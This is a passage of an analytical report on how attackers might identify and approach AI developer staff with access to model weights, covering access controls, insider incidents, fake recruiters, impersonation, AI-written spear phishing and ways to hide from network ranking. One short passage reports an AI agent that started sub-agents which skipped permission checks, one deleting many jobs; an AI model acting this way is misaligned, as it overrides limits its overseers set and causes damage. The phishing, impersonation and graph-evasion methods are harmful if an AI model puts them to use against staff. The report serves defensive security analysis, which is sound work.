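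Anthropic reported that by February 2026 a second employee had to approve requests for access to the weights, only approved company devices could log in to the systems holding them, and anyone using a privileged cloud account had to log in again every hour. In July it added that it validates access separately for each user.

Seniority is not a criterion in any of these rules. The 2024 plans also included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights. A little-known engineer who maintains the storage might then be able to copy a model that a famous researcher could only use.

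Suppose that in the invented firm of six, Femi looks after the storage, Eli can request the weights when a test needs them, and Boris can approve the request. Femi and Eli have weight access, even on days when Eli has no active permission. Ada, who runs the firm, and Dana, who has the most friends, don't have it. If Chen takes over the tests from Eli, weight access moves to Chen that day.

Boris can't open the storage, but an attacker would still want Boris's approval. Staff who can change the software that handles the weights matter for a similar reason, which is presumably why Anthropic's 2024 plans also required a review of changes to production code.

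Well-connected staff could still be more likely to have access to the weights. The earliest employees of a young company, who tend to have the most ties, may keep broad permissions from when everyone did a bit of everything. Engineers who run shared systems may know people in many teams because they help all of them. But a developer that restricts access tightly may limit it to a few specialists who rarely work with anyone else. An outsider can't tell which of these effects is stronger at a given firm.

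The answer may also depend on where a developer keeps the weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers still store weights on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected them to confine weights to data centres over time. Where researchers have copies on their laptops, more people have access, probably including more of those who write papers.

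AI agents have no public profiles, so they can't appear in a staff graph, but employees can give them work on sensitive systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, and nothing in the account suggests that the agents touched any weights.

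### Who counts as an insider

RAND's 2024 study followed an interim report from the year before, and developers still use its five security levels.

| RAND level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

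RAND put insiders at the same level as organised crime because an employee with ordinary skills may already be past many of the defences that a skilled outsider has to break. It advised developers to authorise fewer people to access the weights, set up programmes to detect insider threats, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks, according to a RAND newsletter. The recent security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, so it is unclear whether either company could reliably stop an insider.

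Anthropic's May 2025 policy classified insiders by their access to the systems that process the weights. A "basic" insider had no access, even for a limited time, while a "sophisticated" insider had access or could request it. These terms did not refer to skill or rank, so a junior engineer could be a sophisticated insider when an executive was not.

Under ASL-3, the security standard for its most capable models, Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, out of scope. (ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's level three.) A sophisticated insider still faces obstacles, such as needing a second employee's approval, but Anthropic does not claim that these would be enough to stop one.

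Before May 2025, this exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it that month, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, for example to make biological weapons. It thought that a widely shared trick for getting round the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much.

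In 2025 Anthropic argued that protection against sophisticated insiders was unnecessary, but nine months later, in February 2026, it acknowledged that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope and said that no frontier developer could stop them. The company listed ten controls on the weights but redacted caveats to six of them, so an outsider can't judge how completely they apply.

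In the version of its policy in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer should be able to make a strong case that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation unless other developers do too. But it plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, with a target date of 1 January 2027.

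METR, which evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that protecting model weights was a common element. But Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025 do not appear to separate insiders by whether they can reach the weights. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND's security level two for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons, and level four for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's requires security controls once a model reaches a capability threshold called High. In 2024 OpenAI also described an access system much like Anthropic's, in which several people must approve access to weights and permissions can expire.

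Even Anthropic's definition leaves it unclear how many people it covers. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that the company's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka, an outsider, had guessed that there were 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, but thought there could be 2,000 to 3,000 if the term covered everybody at those companies with access to the machines. An Anthropic employee replied that most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access.

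People at a cloud provider would not appear in a graph of the developer's staff. If 20 of the 60 people who can reach a model's weights work for a cloud provider, even a perfect map of the developer's employees would include at most 40 of them.

### Sixty people among three thousand

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, and 60 of them have weight access. The base rate is 2 per cent. The number of these people that an attacker can expect to find on a list is:

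expected number = length of list × base rate × lift

A random list of 20 names would contain 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 people with weight access on average. In the 2013 study, ranking by closeness found managers with a lift of about 2 overall, and 5.6 at the firm where it did best. The table also includes a lift of 0.5, in case people with weight access tend to have few ties.

| Lift | Expected number with access in the top 20 | Expected number without | Chance of at least one with access |
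|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 56% |
| 5.6 | 2.2 | 17.8 | 91% |

The last column treats the 20 names as independent draws. With a lift of 5.6, the list would probably include somebody with access, but about 18 of the 20 people would still lack it, and the graph would not show which. An attacker who approached all 20 would give those 18 people a chance to report the approach.

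The two lifts from 2013 are for managers, and the lift for weight access could be different. A ranking that is good at finding managers helps only if managers have access more often than other staff. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 staff are managers and, as in the 2013 study, 76 per cent of the people on the list are managers. Suppose also that managers on the list are no more likely to have access than managers who aren't on it, and that the same is true of non-managers. The lift for weight access then depends on how many of the 60 people with access are managers.

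| Managers among the 60 with access | Expected number with access in the top 20 | Lift for weight access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

In the first row, for example, the list has 15.2 managers and 4.8 other people. The share with access is 3 in 500 for managers and 57 in 2,500 for the others, which gives about 0.2 people with access on the list. The ranking has a lift of 4.6 for finding managers in all three rows, but for finding people with weight access it ranges from half as good as a random pick to more than twice as good. An outsider would need to know who has access to tell which row applies.

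Lift can exceed 5.6 when the people being sought make up a smaller share of staff. At the firm where that figure was measured, about 15 per cent of people with known jobs were managers, so even a perfect list would have had a lift of just under 7. If only 2 per cent of staff have access to the weights, a perfect list would have a lift of 50.

Odds, the ratio of hits to misses, allow a fairer comparison between groups of such different sizes. The ranking at that firm improved the odds about 27 times, from about one manager for every six non-managers to nearly five for every one. The same gain here would improve the odds from one person with access for every 49 without to about 27 for every 49, so the list would contain about seven people with access. But this assumes that the ranking would find people with access as well as it found managers at the best of the six firms, and there is no evidence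 that it would.

Access to the weights depends on a person's work, so a job description is probably a better clue to who has it than a high centrality score. No public study has measured how reliable either clue is.

### Three incidents involving insiders

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The engineer has not been convicted. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint says the company found a recorder on 30 September plugged into the back of a conference room television. It alleges that the engineer had been near the room about six times that month without authority to enter it. The company then installed a camera, which allegedly filmed the engineer going in and checking behind the television.

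OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that this person improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The news report doesn't say how well connected the engineer was or mention any use of public profiles. The complaint describes inquiries through a productivity tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, which is an easier way for an employee to find out where colleagues meet than searching LinkedIn.

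If the allegations are true, the recorder was better suited to stealing know-how than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some technical insights.

In the other well-known case, a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. While working at Google, Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software that Google's AI data centres use to train and run models, but did not include a model's weights.

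Ding's job gave him access to the files, and the charges did not depend on his having many connections at the company. The 2024 indictment dates the first copying to several weeks before the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding to offer him a senior post. It does not explain how the start-up found him. A public profile may have helped, but there is no sign that one led to the theft.

People outside a developer's staff can also misuse access. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used the models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key let the contractors send requests to the models, but they did not take any weights.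 A graph of Anthropic's employees would not have included these contractors.

In each of the three incidents, the opportunity seems to have come from the person's own job, and no account mentions a map of the staff. But none of the incidents involved stolen weights, and three are too few to show how often central staff are involved in theft. They also exclude any undiscovered thefts.

### Reaching the weights through somebody else

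An attacker may not need the list to include the people with access to the weights. Finding somebody who knows them could be enough, and well-connected staff are more likely to know them.

Suppose a well-connected employee at the firm of 3,000 has ties to 100 colleagues, and people with weight access are no more or less likely than others to be among them. On average, two of the 100 have access, and the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. For an employee with 30 ties, that chance is about 45 per cent. So most people near the top of the ranking probably have a direct tie to someone who can reach the weights.

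However, 98 of the 100 colleagues have no access, the same proportion as in the whole firm. The graph brings the attacker close to someone with access but doesn't identify that person.

A well-connected employee might be able to find out who can reach the weights. People at work often ask who looks after a particular system, and a helpful colleague will usually answer or pass the question on. An attacker who had won the employee's trust could ask for an introduction, and one impersonating the employee might send a message and let staff forward it to the right person. Either way, the firm's own staff would identify who has access, which the graph can't do.

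The finding about managers is more useful for this purpose, because a message that seems to come from a manager can deceive its recipient even if that manager has no access to the weights.

It is less clear how much the graph adds to what an attacker could find without it. Companies publish the names of their senior executives, and many employees give their job titles on LinkedIn. The graph would mainly add the names of less prominent people whom a particular employee knows and trusts. Nobody has measured how much more often staff act on a message from such a person than on one from a well-known executive.

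An attacker who sent a convincing message would also still have several steps to complete before copying the weights. Under the controls Anthropic describes, a stolen password would not be enough, because the system also checks for a physical key and an approved device, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. The attacker would probably have to persuade an employee with access to act for them, and a second employee would have to approve the request.

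Requiring a second approval may protect less against deception than it seems to. Suppose an attacker can fool any one employee one time in ten. If the attacker had to fool two employees separately, the chance of success would be one in a hundred. But the second employee gets the request from a real colleague who sincerely believes it is legitimate. If they approve nine out of ten such requests, the attacker succeeds nine times in a hundred, almost as often as with no second approval. The second approval would help much more if the second employee checked the reason for the request with someone other than that colleague.

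## How staff information has been used against technology companies

Foreign intelligence services and fraudsters have used information about people to recruit them, follow them, impersonate someone they might trust, and get hired alongside them. In the best-documented recent cases, nobody stole model weights, and most of the targets did not work for AI developers. But these cases show how attackers choose whom to approach, and the published accounts don't describe attackers ranking staff by their position in a network.

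### Fake recruiters

On 3 June 2026 the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned about Chinese military intelligence, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, whose *Safeguarding our secrets* describes intelligence officers who pose as recruiters for consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms and advertise jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork.

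The officers want military personnel, people who hold security clearances, and people with only indirect access to government information, such as academics and journalists. AI developers are not on the list, but an engineer who answered a similar advert could go through the same stages, since the stages don't depend on the kind of secret being sought.

Contact develops slowly. The recruiters rank the résumés they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They may interview applicants by video while hiding who they are, and then ask for a trial report on an ordinary subject such as international trade. Later they say the client needs more privileged material, and at some point they usually move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report. The first report may break no rules, so the applicant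 has already taken money from the recruiters by the time a request is clearly improper.

These recruiters rank people by likely access, which a staff graph doesn't record. Applicants supply the information themselves, and a résumé usually contains more detail about someone's duties than a friend list does. An advert can also reach people the graph would miss or rank last. In the invented firm of six, Femi has only one tie to a colleague but could answer an advert as easily as Dana.

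Personal networks play a smaller part. Fake recruiters add many mutual contacts to make their profiles look genuine, according to guidance in the Canadian version of the Five Eyes bulletin. The guidance also says that one sign of a suspicious job advert is an interest in finding further recruits through the applicant's network. Intelligence services may also approach the friends and family of people in sensitive positions. In each case the recruiter works outwards from one person and doesn't need a map of the whole organisation.

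The bulletin contains little evidence that an outsider could check. The agencies say they have identified people who sold information this way, and that some faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances, but they give no names or numbers. China has repeatedly rejected such claims as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

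A week later American officials gave more detail about one operation when they seized 13 websites of consulting companies that they said were fake. According to the Justice Department, the operators began creating the sites in November 2023, used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and pressed applicants for "insider" information. They advertised on several hiring platforms, including Wellfound, a site for start-up jobs, but the positions were for analysts and consultants on international affairs. The operators denied that any foreign government was involved, and the department announced no arrests with the seizures.

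Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, reports that much of the FBI's information about the sites came from targets who thought something was wrong, for example because the payments were in cryptocurrency. Other warning signs in the Canadian guidance are a senior job title for someone who looks very young, a company with no physical address, and an "expert" post that requires little experience.

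The more people apply to an advert, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 30 people apply and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 96 per cent. But investigators learn mostly about operations that somebody reported, so the known cases can't show how often the method works. The FBI believes there are other sites like these.

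In an older case, US prosecutors said that Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, identified experts at leading aviation companies and invited them to China, often to give a talk at a university. An engineer from GE Aviation made such a trip in 2017. Xu later asked the engineer for a list of the files on a work laptop, but by then GE Aviation was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

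Xu chose people for their expertise, which they had reason to make public, and then tried to find out what they had access to by asking them. A spy seeking model weights could do the same with an engineer who responded to a first approach, and the engineer's place in the staff network would matter very little.

### Files on Palantir's employees

On 18 November 2026 American prosecutors announced the indictment of a Russian national who they allege gathered information on employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company for the Russian government. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists the charges as conspiring to act as a foreign agent, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and fraud with identity documents.

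The department did not name the company, but the BBC's Russian service and Reuters identified it as Palantir, whose data analysis software the Pentagon and Ukraine use, according to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026). The defendant could face up to 21 years in prison, but the case has not yet gone to trial.

The defendant's handlers allegedly supplied "target packages", files on individual people prepared for whoever will approach or watch them. According to Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, the packages covered several employees, including one executive. They listed each employee's relatives, career history and home address, and assessed the employee's "strengths and weaknesses". The defendant allegedly posed as a food delivery driver to check who lived at the addresses. Investigators say all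 four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees.

Most of the information in a package could have come from public or commercially available records. Many people put their careers on LinkedIn, and American data brokers sell home addresses and the names of relatives. Martin doesn't trace the packages to any source, but mentions that the defendant's own accounts contained Google searches for employees' home addresses, so at least some of the research used open sources. The assessments of strengths and weaknesses are harder to explain this way. Somebody may have guessed them from a career history or learned them from a person who knew the employee.

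Public information also explains the choice of company. *Criminal Complaint* (Wong, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, notes that open-source records and news outlets linked the company to the war in Ukraine. It is less clear why the handlers chose these particular employees, though they would not have needed a graph to find an executive.

The relatives listed in the packages form a kind of network, which could help somebody find or frighten a person but would not help to rank colleagues. Prosecutors may also know more about the handlers' methods than they have disclosed. Wong included only the facts needed to justify an arrest, so the lack of any mention of network analysis is weak evidence that nobody did any.

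The defendant was also instructed to visit a coffee shop near the Palo Alto office to identify employees and photograph their laptops, according to Miller (2026), in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. The defendant carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely, to collect data from any employees in range. According to Martin, it is not clear from the filings whether they collected any. Someone who knows where a company's office is can find staff nearby without having files on them or knowing their names, but can't choose which employees they find.

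The surveillance became obvious in September, when the defendant allegedly followed an employee for almost 30 miles towards San Francisco and ran a red light as she tried to get away. She called emergency services and sought help from a police car. Palantir then gave police security footage that showed the same rented car outside the office on earlier days. The case became public after an arrest in October. The FBI recovered employee dossiers, two laptops, forged documents and about $18,000 in cash.

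Prosecutors describe an attempt to target and harass employees because their company was helping Ukraine, not an attempt to steal technology. Nothing in Martin's account suggests that anyone asked an employee for access to Palantir's systems. The case is therefore evidence that a state will prepare files on technology workers and send someone to their homes, but not that doing so gives the state access to a company's systems.

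The operation was also cheap. The defendant allegedly received three payments of $15,000. Even at a hundred times that total, the operation would have cost $4.5 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Cost would hardly stop a state from doing the same to the staff of an AI developer. The greater constraint is that a person who feels threatened may go to the police, as this employee did.

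### Borrowing an employee's name

An attacker can use an employee's identity without contacting that employee. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a group that impersonated prominent economists and AI experts in July 2026 to steal passwords. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and considers it aligned with China.

The impersonation had started in February, when the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank about the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior technology official at the White House, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. They first invited experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist, or to help with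 a Senate report on export controls, and only later sent malicious files or links to pages that asked for a password.

*China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that the hackers started a conversation about the recipient's own work before trying to get into the recipient's cloud accounts. Opening this way makes a stranger's message look more like ordinary professional contact. The first message may contain nothing harmful, so the best warning sign is a later request, such as one to log in on an unexpected page.

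The only staff information this needed was the name and job of someone whose message a policy analyst would want to answer, which a news article or a LinkedIn profile can provide. It makes no difference how many friends the employee has inside Anthropic, because the recipient worked elsewhere and couldn't see that network either.

A tie between the supposed sender and the recipient is more useful. Reuters identified one of the recipients as Alex Engler, who, like Parker, is a former White House official. If the hackers posed as Parker when writing to Engler, the two officials' public careers would have made the message plausible even if they had barely met. A shared employer is a poor basis for ranking staff, but it may be enough to make a false message convincing, because the recipient only has to believe that the supposed sender would write to them.

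Proofpoint links the group to China through its malware, servers and targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). The targets are probably the weakest evidence of the three, because other governments also want to know what the United States plans to do about AI. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

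The hackers wrote to fewer than ten people, all connected with AI policy. Proofpoint took this as a sign that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not steal technology. Such a short list suggests careful selection, but the recipients' published work would have been enough to identify them. Stan's report doesn't say whether any of them gave up a password, so we can't tell from this campaign how well the method works.

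Employees of a developer can check a message from a supposed colleague by looking up the sender in the company's directory or asking them in person. In Elyashar's experiment, staff used this kind of check to catch one of the fake accounts, which had posed as a colleague. The think tank analyst could not do this. An outside expert who gets a message from a well-known name has to find another way to reach the real person.

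### Applying for the job

Anthropic mentions job applicants with false identities in its share-offering filing, and such applicants have also sought jobs at other companies. The better-documented cases mostly involve North Korean workers who take remote technology jobs to earn money for their government.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist fraud, said in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers. The applicant had taken part in four video interviews and passed a background check, because the stolen identity belonged to a real person. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. As soon as the worker's company laptop arrived, it began to load malware. The security team noticed and cut the laptop off the same day, and KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

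In June 2025, American prosecutors described schemes that had placed North Korean workers at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the workers' company laptops at home so that the workers appeared to log in from inside the country. One person involved in the schemes used this kind of access to take files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained export-controlled technical data.

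These schemes require very little information about the target's existing staff. The applicant needs a real person's identity, a believable career and a job advert. The advert may state which team the new employee will join and what systems they will work on, so the applicant can choose a job by its likely access. An outsider with a staff graph has to guess what each person does.

Under controls like Anthropic's, a new employee wouldn't start with access to the weights. A North Korean worker who mainly wants a salary has good reason to avoid attention. A spy might be more patient, and after a year or two could have the same permissions as an honest engineer in the same job.

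Amazon said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. If a company received 1,800 such applications and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly accepted, there would still be an 83 per cent chance that it hired at least one of the applicants. A developer whose staff doubles every year has to screen many strangers quickly, which gives such applicants more chances to be hired than they would have at a company that hires slowly.

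Signs of a false applicant tend to appear in the practical details of the job. A new employee may ask for a laptop to be sent to an address that doesn't match their records, log in from an unexpected place or avoid appearing on camera. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a recent move or a broken webcam.

### What AI makes cheaper

Attackers already use AI in these schemes. The operators of the fake consulting firms used it for photographs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep technology jobs, although some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The scheme therefore no longer depends on people with years of training.

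The study that researchers cite most often on deceiving existing staff is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), in which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. Phishing means sending a fraudulent message to get someone to click a link or reveal a password, and spear phishing means tailoring that message to one person. Each volunteer received one of four kinds of email.

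| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tailored it (generic phishing) | 12% | 4–30% |
| Human experts | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI, with a human correcting it | 56% | 37–73% |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, assuming about 25 people per group. The ranges for generic and tailored emails don't overlap, so tailoring clearly worked. But the groups are too small to show that AI was as good as the experts. The true rate for AI could have been 15 percentage points higher or lower than the experts'.

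The AI also searched for public information about the volunteers. What it found was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of them, and it produced an inaccurate profile for 4 per cent. The researchers used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so they presumably do better research and write better messages.

Later tests suggest the same, though they measured different things. Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training, compared simulated attacks written by AI with those written by its own specialists. The AI's emails were 31 per cent less effective than the specialists' in 2023 but 24 per cent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits when companies worry about AI phishing, and it designed both the test and the AI.

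The click rate was much lower in a test that Heiding ran with Reuters in 2025, in which about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails written with the help of ordinary chatbots. The emails were aimed at older people in general and did not use research on each recipient, which may explain why the rate was close to the 12 per cent for generic phishing in the earlier study.

A click on a phishing link is only the start of an attack. The link may lead to a page that asks for a password, but the password would not be enough at a developer that requires a physical security key. An approved request for access to the weights would be much closer to what a thief needs, and no published test has measured how often AI-written messages persuade staff at a frontier developer to approve one.

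AI can also help identify anonymous writers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February 2026, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match accounts that belonged to the same person. One test matched users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to LinkedIn profiles. In its best result across several tests, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches at 90 per cent precision. The best older method found almost none at the same precision.

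Many employees complain about AI developers only anonymously. If a language model could connect such a complaint to a name, a recruiter would know who was unhappy and why.

The published result probably overstates how easily a careful employee could be identified. The researchers needed to know which matches were correct, so they used Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked them to their real identities, then removed the links. People who publish such links have less reason to hide other clues than someone secretly criticising their employer.

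Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a true match. Suppose the system examines 1,000 accounts that all have one. At 68 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision, it names 680 people correctly and about 76 wrongly. If only 100 of the 1,000 accounts have a true match and the number of wrong names stays the same, it names 68 correctly and 76 wrongly, so more than half the names are wrong. Someone looking for a developer's critics among all the users of a discussion site would be closer to the second case.

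Recruiters and impostors also need to be persuasive, and AI systems now are. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The study provides little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to betray their employer. Giving to charity is legal and most people approve of it, whereas an engineer who copies model weights for a stranger risks prison. The study is more relevant to smaller requests that seem harmless, such as a question about which team looks after a system.

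### Researching people and choosing people

All this makes it cheaper to research and approach a person whom the attacker has already chosen. Choosing the right person is a separate problem, and a simple formula shows why the difference matters:

expected successes = n × p × c

Here n is the number of people the attacker approaches, p is the share of them who have weight access, and c is the chance that an approach works. The table starts with 20 random staff at the invented developer where 60 of 3,000 people have access. Two values of c come from the 2024 click rates, so "success" means only that somebody with access clicks. The last column assumes that each person approached has a one in 50 chance of reporting the approach.

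| Case | n | p | c | Expected successes | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic messages | 20 | 2% | 12% | 0.05 | 33% |
| Tailored messages | 20 | 2% | 54% | 0.2 | 33% |
| Tailored messages to more people | 200 | 2% | 54% | 2.2 | 98% |
| Tailored messages to better-chosen people | 20 | 20% | 54% | 2.2 | 33% |

AI clearly helps with the second and third cases. It raises c by tailoring messages, and it raises n because each message costs so little. The fourth case has as many expected successes as the third but takes a tenth of the approaches, so the risk that someone reports one is much lower. But the attacker would need to know something about who has access, and none of the phishing or persuasion experiments tested whether AI can find that out.

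AI may even make centrality less useful to an attacker, because it reduces the work of researching each person. If a human analyst needs half an hour per person, researching a staff of 3,000 would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, so a ranking helps the analyst decide whom to research first. An attacker with AI can research everybody and doesn't need a ranking for that purpose.

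Researching everybody, however, would produce 3,000 files, most of them about people who can't reach the weights, and would not reveal who can. At the 2024 error rate of 4 per cent, about 120 of those files would be inaccurate, twice the number of people with access.

AI could help attackers choose whom to target if it found clues to access in what staff publish about their work. A language model can read thousands of job histories and compare how people describe their duties, which a centrality score ignores. This is probably a greater danger than a better graph, because access depends on the job. But public descriptions are often vague or out of date, and some people who can reach the weights publish nothing. To measure how well such a search works, someone would have to compare its results with a developer's real access list, and no developer has published such a test.

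## What reduces the risk, and what it costs

A developer can make its staff graph harder to build, mislead anyone who ranks the people in it, help staff refuse an approach, or ensure that no one person has enough access to steal a model. Limiting access should protect the weights best, because it also stops attackers who didn't use a staff graph.

### Publishing less

Fire and colleagues concluded that organisations wanting to hide their leaders and structure "must enforce strict policies" on employees' use of social media, but they did not test any such policy. An employee who hides their friend list achieves very little if colleagues leave theirs public. If the employee has 40 friends at the firm and one in ten of them also hide their lists, 36 of the employee's ties stay visible. Nine in ten would have to hide their lists to reduce that to four.

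Leaving the employer's name off the profile reduces the risk more. The 2012 crawler left out of its graph anyone whose profile didn't mention the firm, along with all their ties. A more careful attacker could still guess that someone with 30 friends at the firm works there.

The name of the storage system somebody works on is probably the most useful detail to leave out of profiles and job adverts, since it is a clue to who can access the model weights. An engineer who writes "infrastructure" instead loses little, although a recruiter looking for storage specialists may not find them.

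A developer can also cut back its contributor lists. Removing the labels that show who did what, as in DeepSeek's reports, would hide more than removing a few names from a list of hundreds. But researchers use those labels to show future employers what they contributed. The developer may not mind removing them, since rivals would find it harder to poach its staff, and that is a reason to be wary when a company says it has removed credits purely for security.

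Hiding staff information also makes research and reporting harder for outsiders. Zegart and Johnston needed DeepSeek's author lists to study where its researchers trained, and journalists use public career histories to count how many people leave a developer. A company that removes its team pages should at least keep a working contact address for people who want to report a fault in a model.

These measures cannot recall data that others have already copied, so they protect next year's recruits better than current staff. That is still useful at a developer that doubles in size every year.

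### Rearranging the graph

If employees can't hide their ties, they could change them. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, asked how a well-connected person could fall in the rankings without losing influence. They proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-complete for closeness and betweenness, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A simple rule of thumb worked well anyway. They called it ROAM, for "remove one, add many":

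1. Choose the friend who has the most ties, and end that friendship.
2. Introduce that friend to some of your other friends, starting with those who have the fewest ties.

The first step lowers the person's own scores. The second raises other people's scores and creates indirect routes to replace the lost tie.

In the invented firm of six, Dana has the most ties. Boris is Dana's best-connected friend, so Dana unfriends him and introduces him to Chen and Femi. This raises the number of ties in the firm from seven to eight.

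| Person | Ties, before → after | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 → 2 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.05 → 0 |
| Boris | 3 → 4 | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.35 |
| Chen | 2 → 3 | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| Dana | 4 → 3 | 0.83 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.15 |
| Eli | 2 → 2 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0 → 0.03 |
| Femi | 1 → 2 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0 → 0.03 |

Dana used to rank first on all three measures, and now Boris does. Dana can still reach Boris through Chen, Eli or Femi, so news would travel between them almost as easily as before.

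But someone is still at the top of the attacker's list. Making Dana safer has put Boris at greater risk, and Femi, who used to rank last on ties and closeness, is now level with Ada and Eli. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, a 2023 paper on a related method, acknowledges that it did not consider side effects on other people. It also warns that criminals could use such methods to avoid police analysis. A dishonest employee could use them to avoid analysis by their own employer.

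Waniek and colleagues tested ROAM on three terrorist networks, on anonymised fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on randomly generated graphs. Changing a handful of ties was enough to disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position among the September 11 hijackers. In general, the more ties a person could change, the further they fell in the rankings. With four changes per round, the person's influence stayed the same or grew in four of the six cases in the main results. Influence was measured as the number of people a message would reach in a simulation, which may not match influence in an office.

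They also designed a network to hide its leader from the start. The leader deals only with two groups of lieutenants, who deal with everybody else. With 400 people and five lieutenants in each group, the leader could have ten ties while each lieutenant has at least 161. No company would reorganise this way just to hide someone on Facebook, but a specialist who looks after weight storage and deals with only a few colleagues already has much the same protection.

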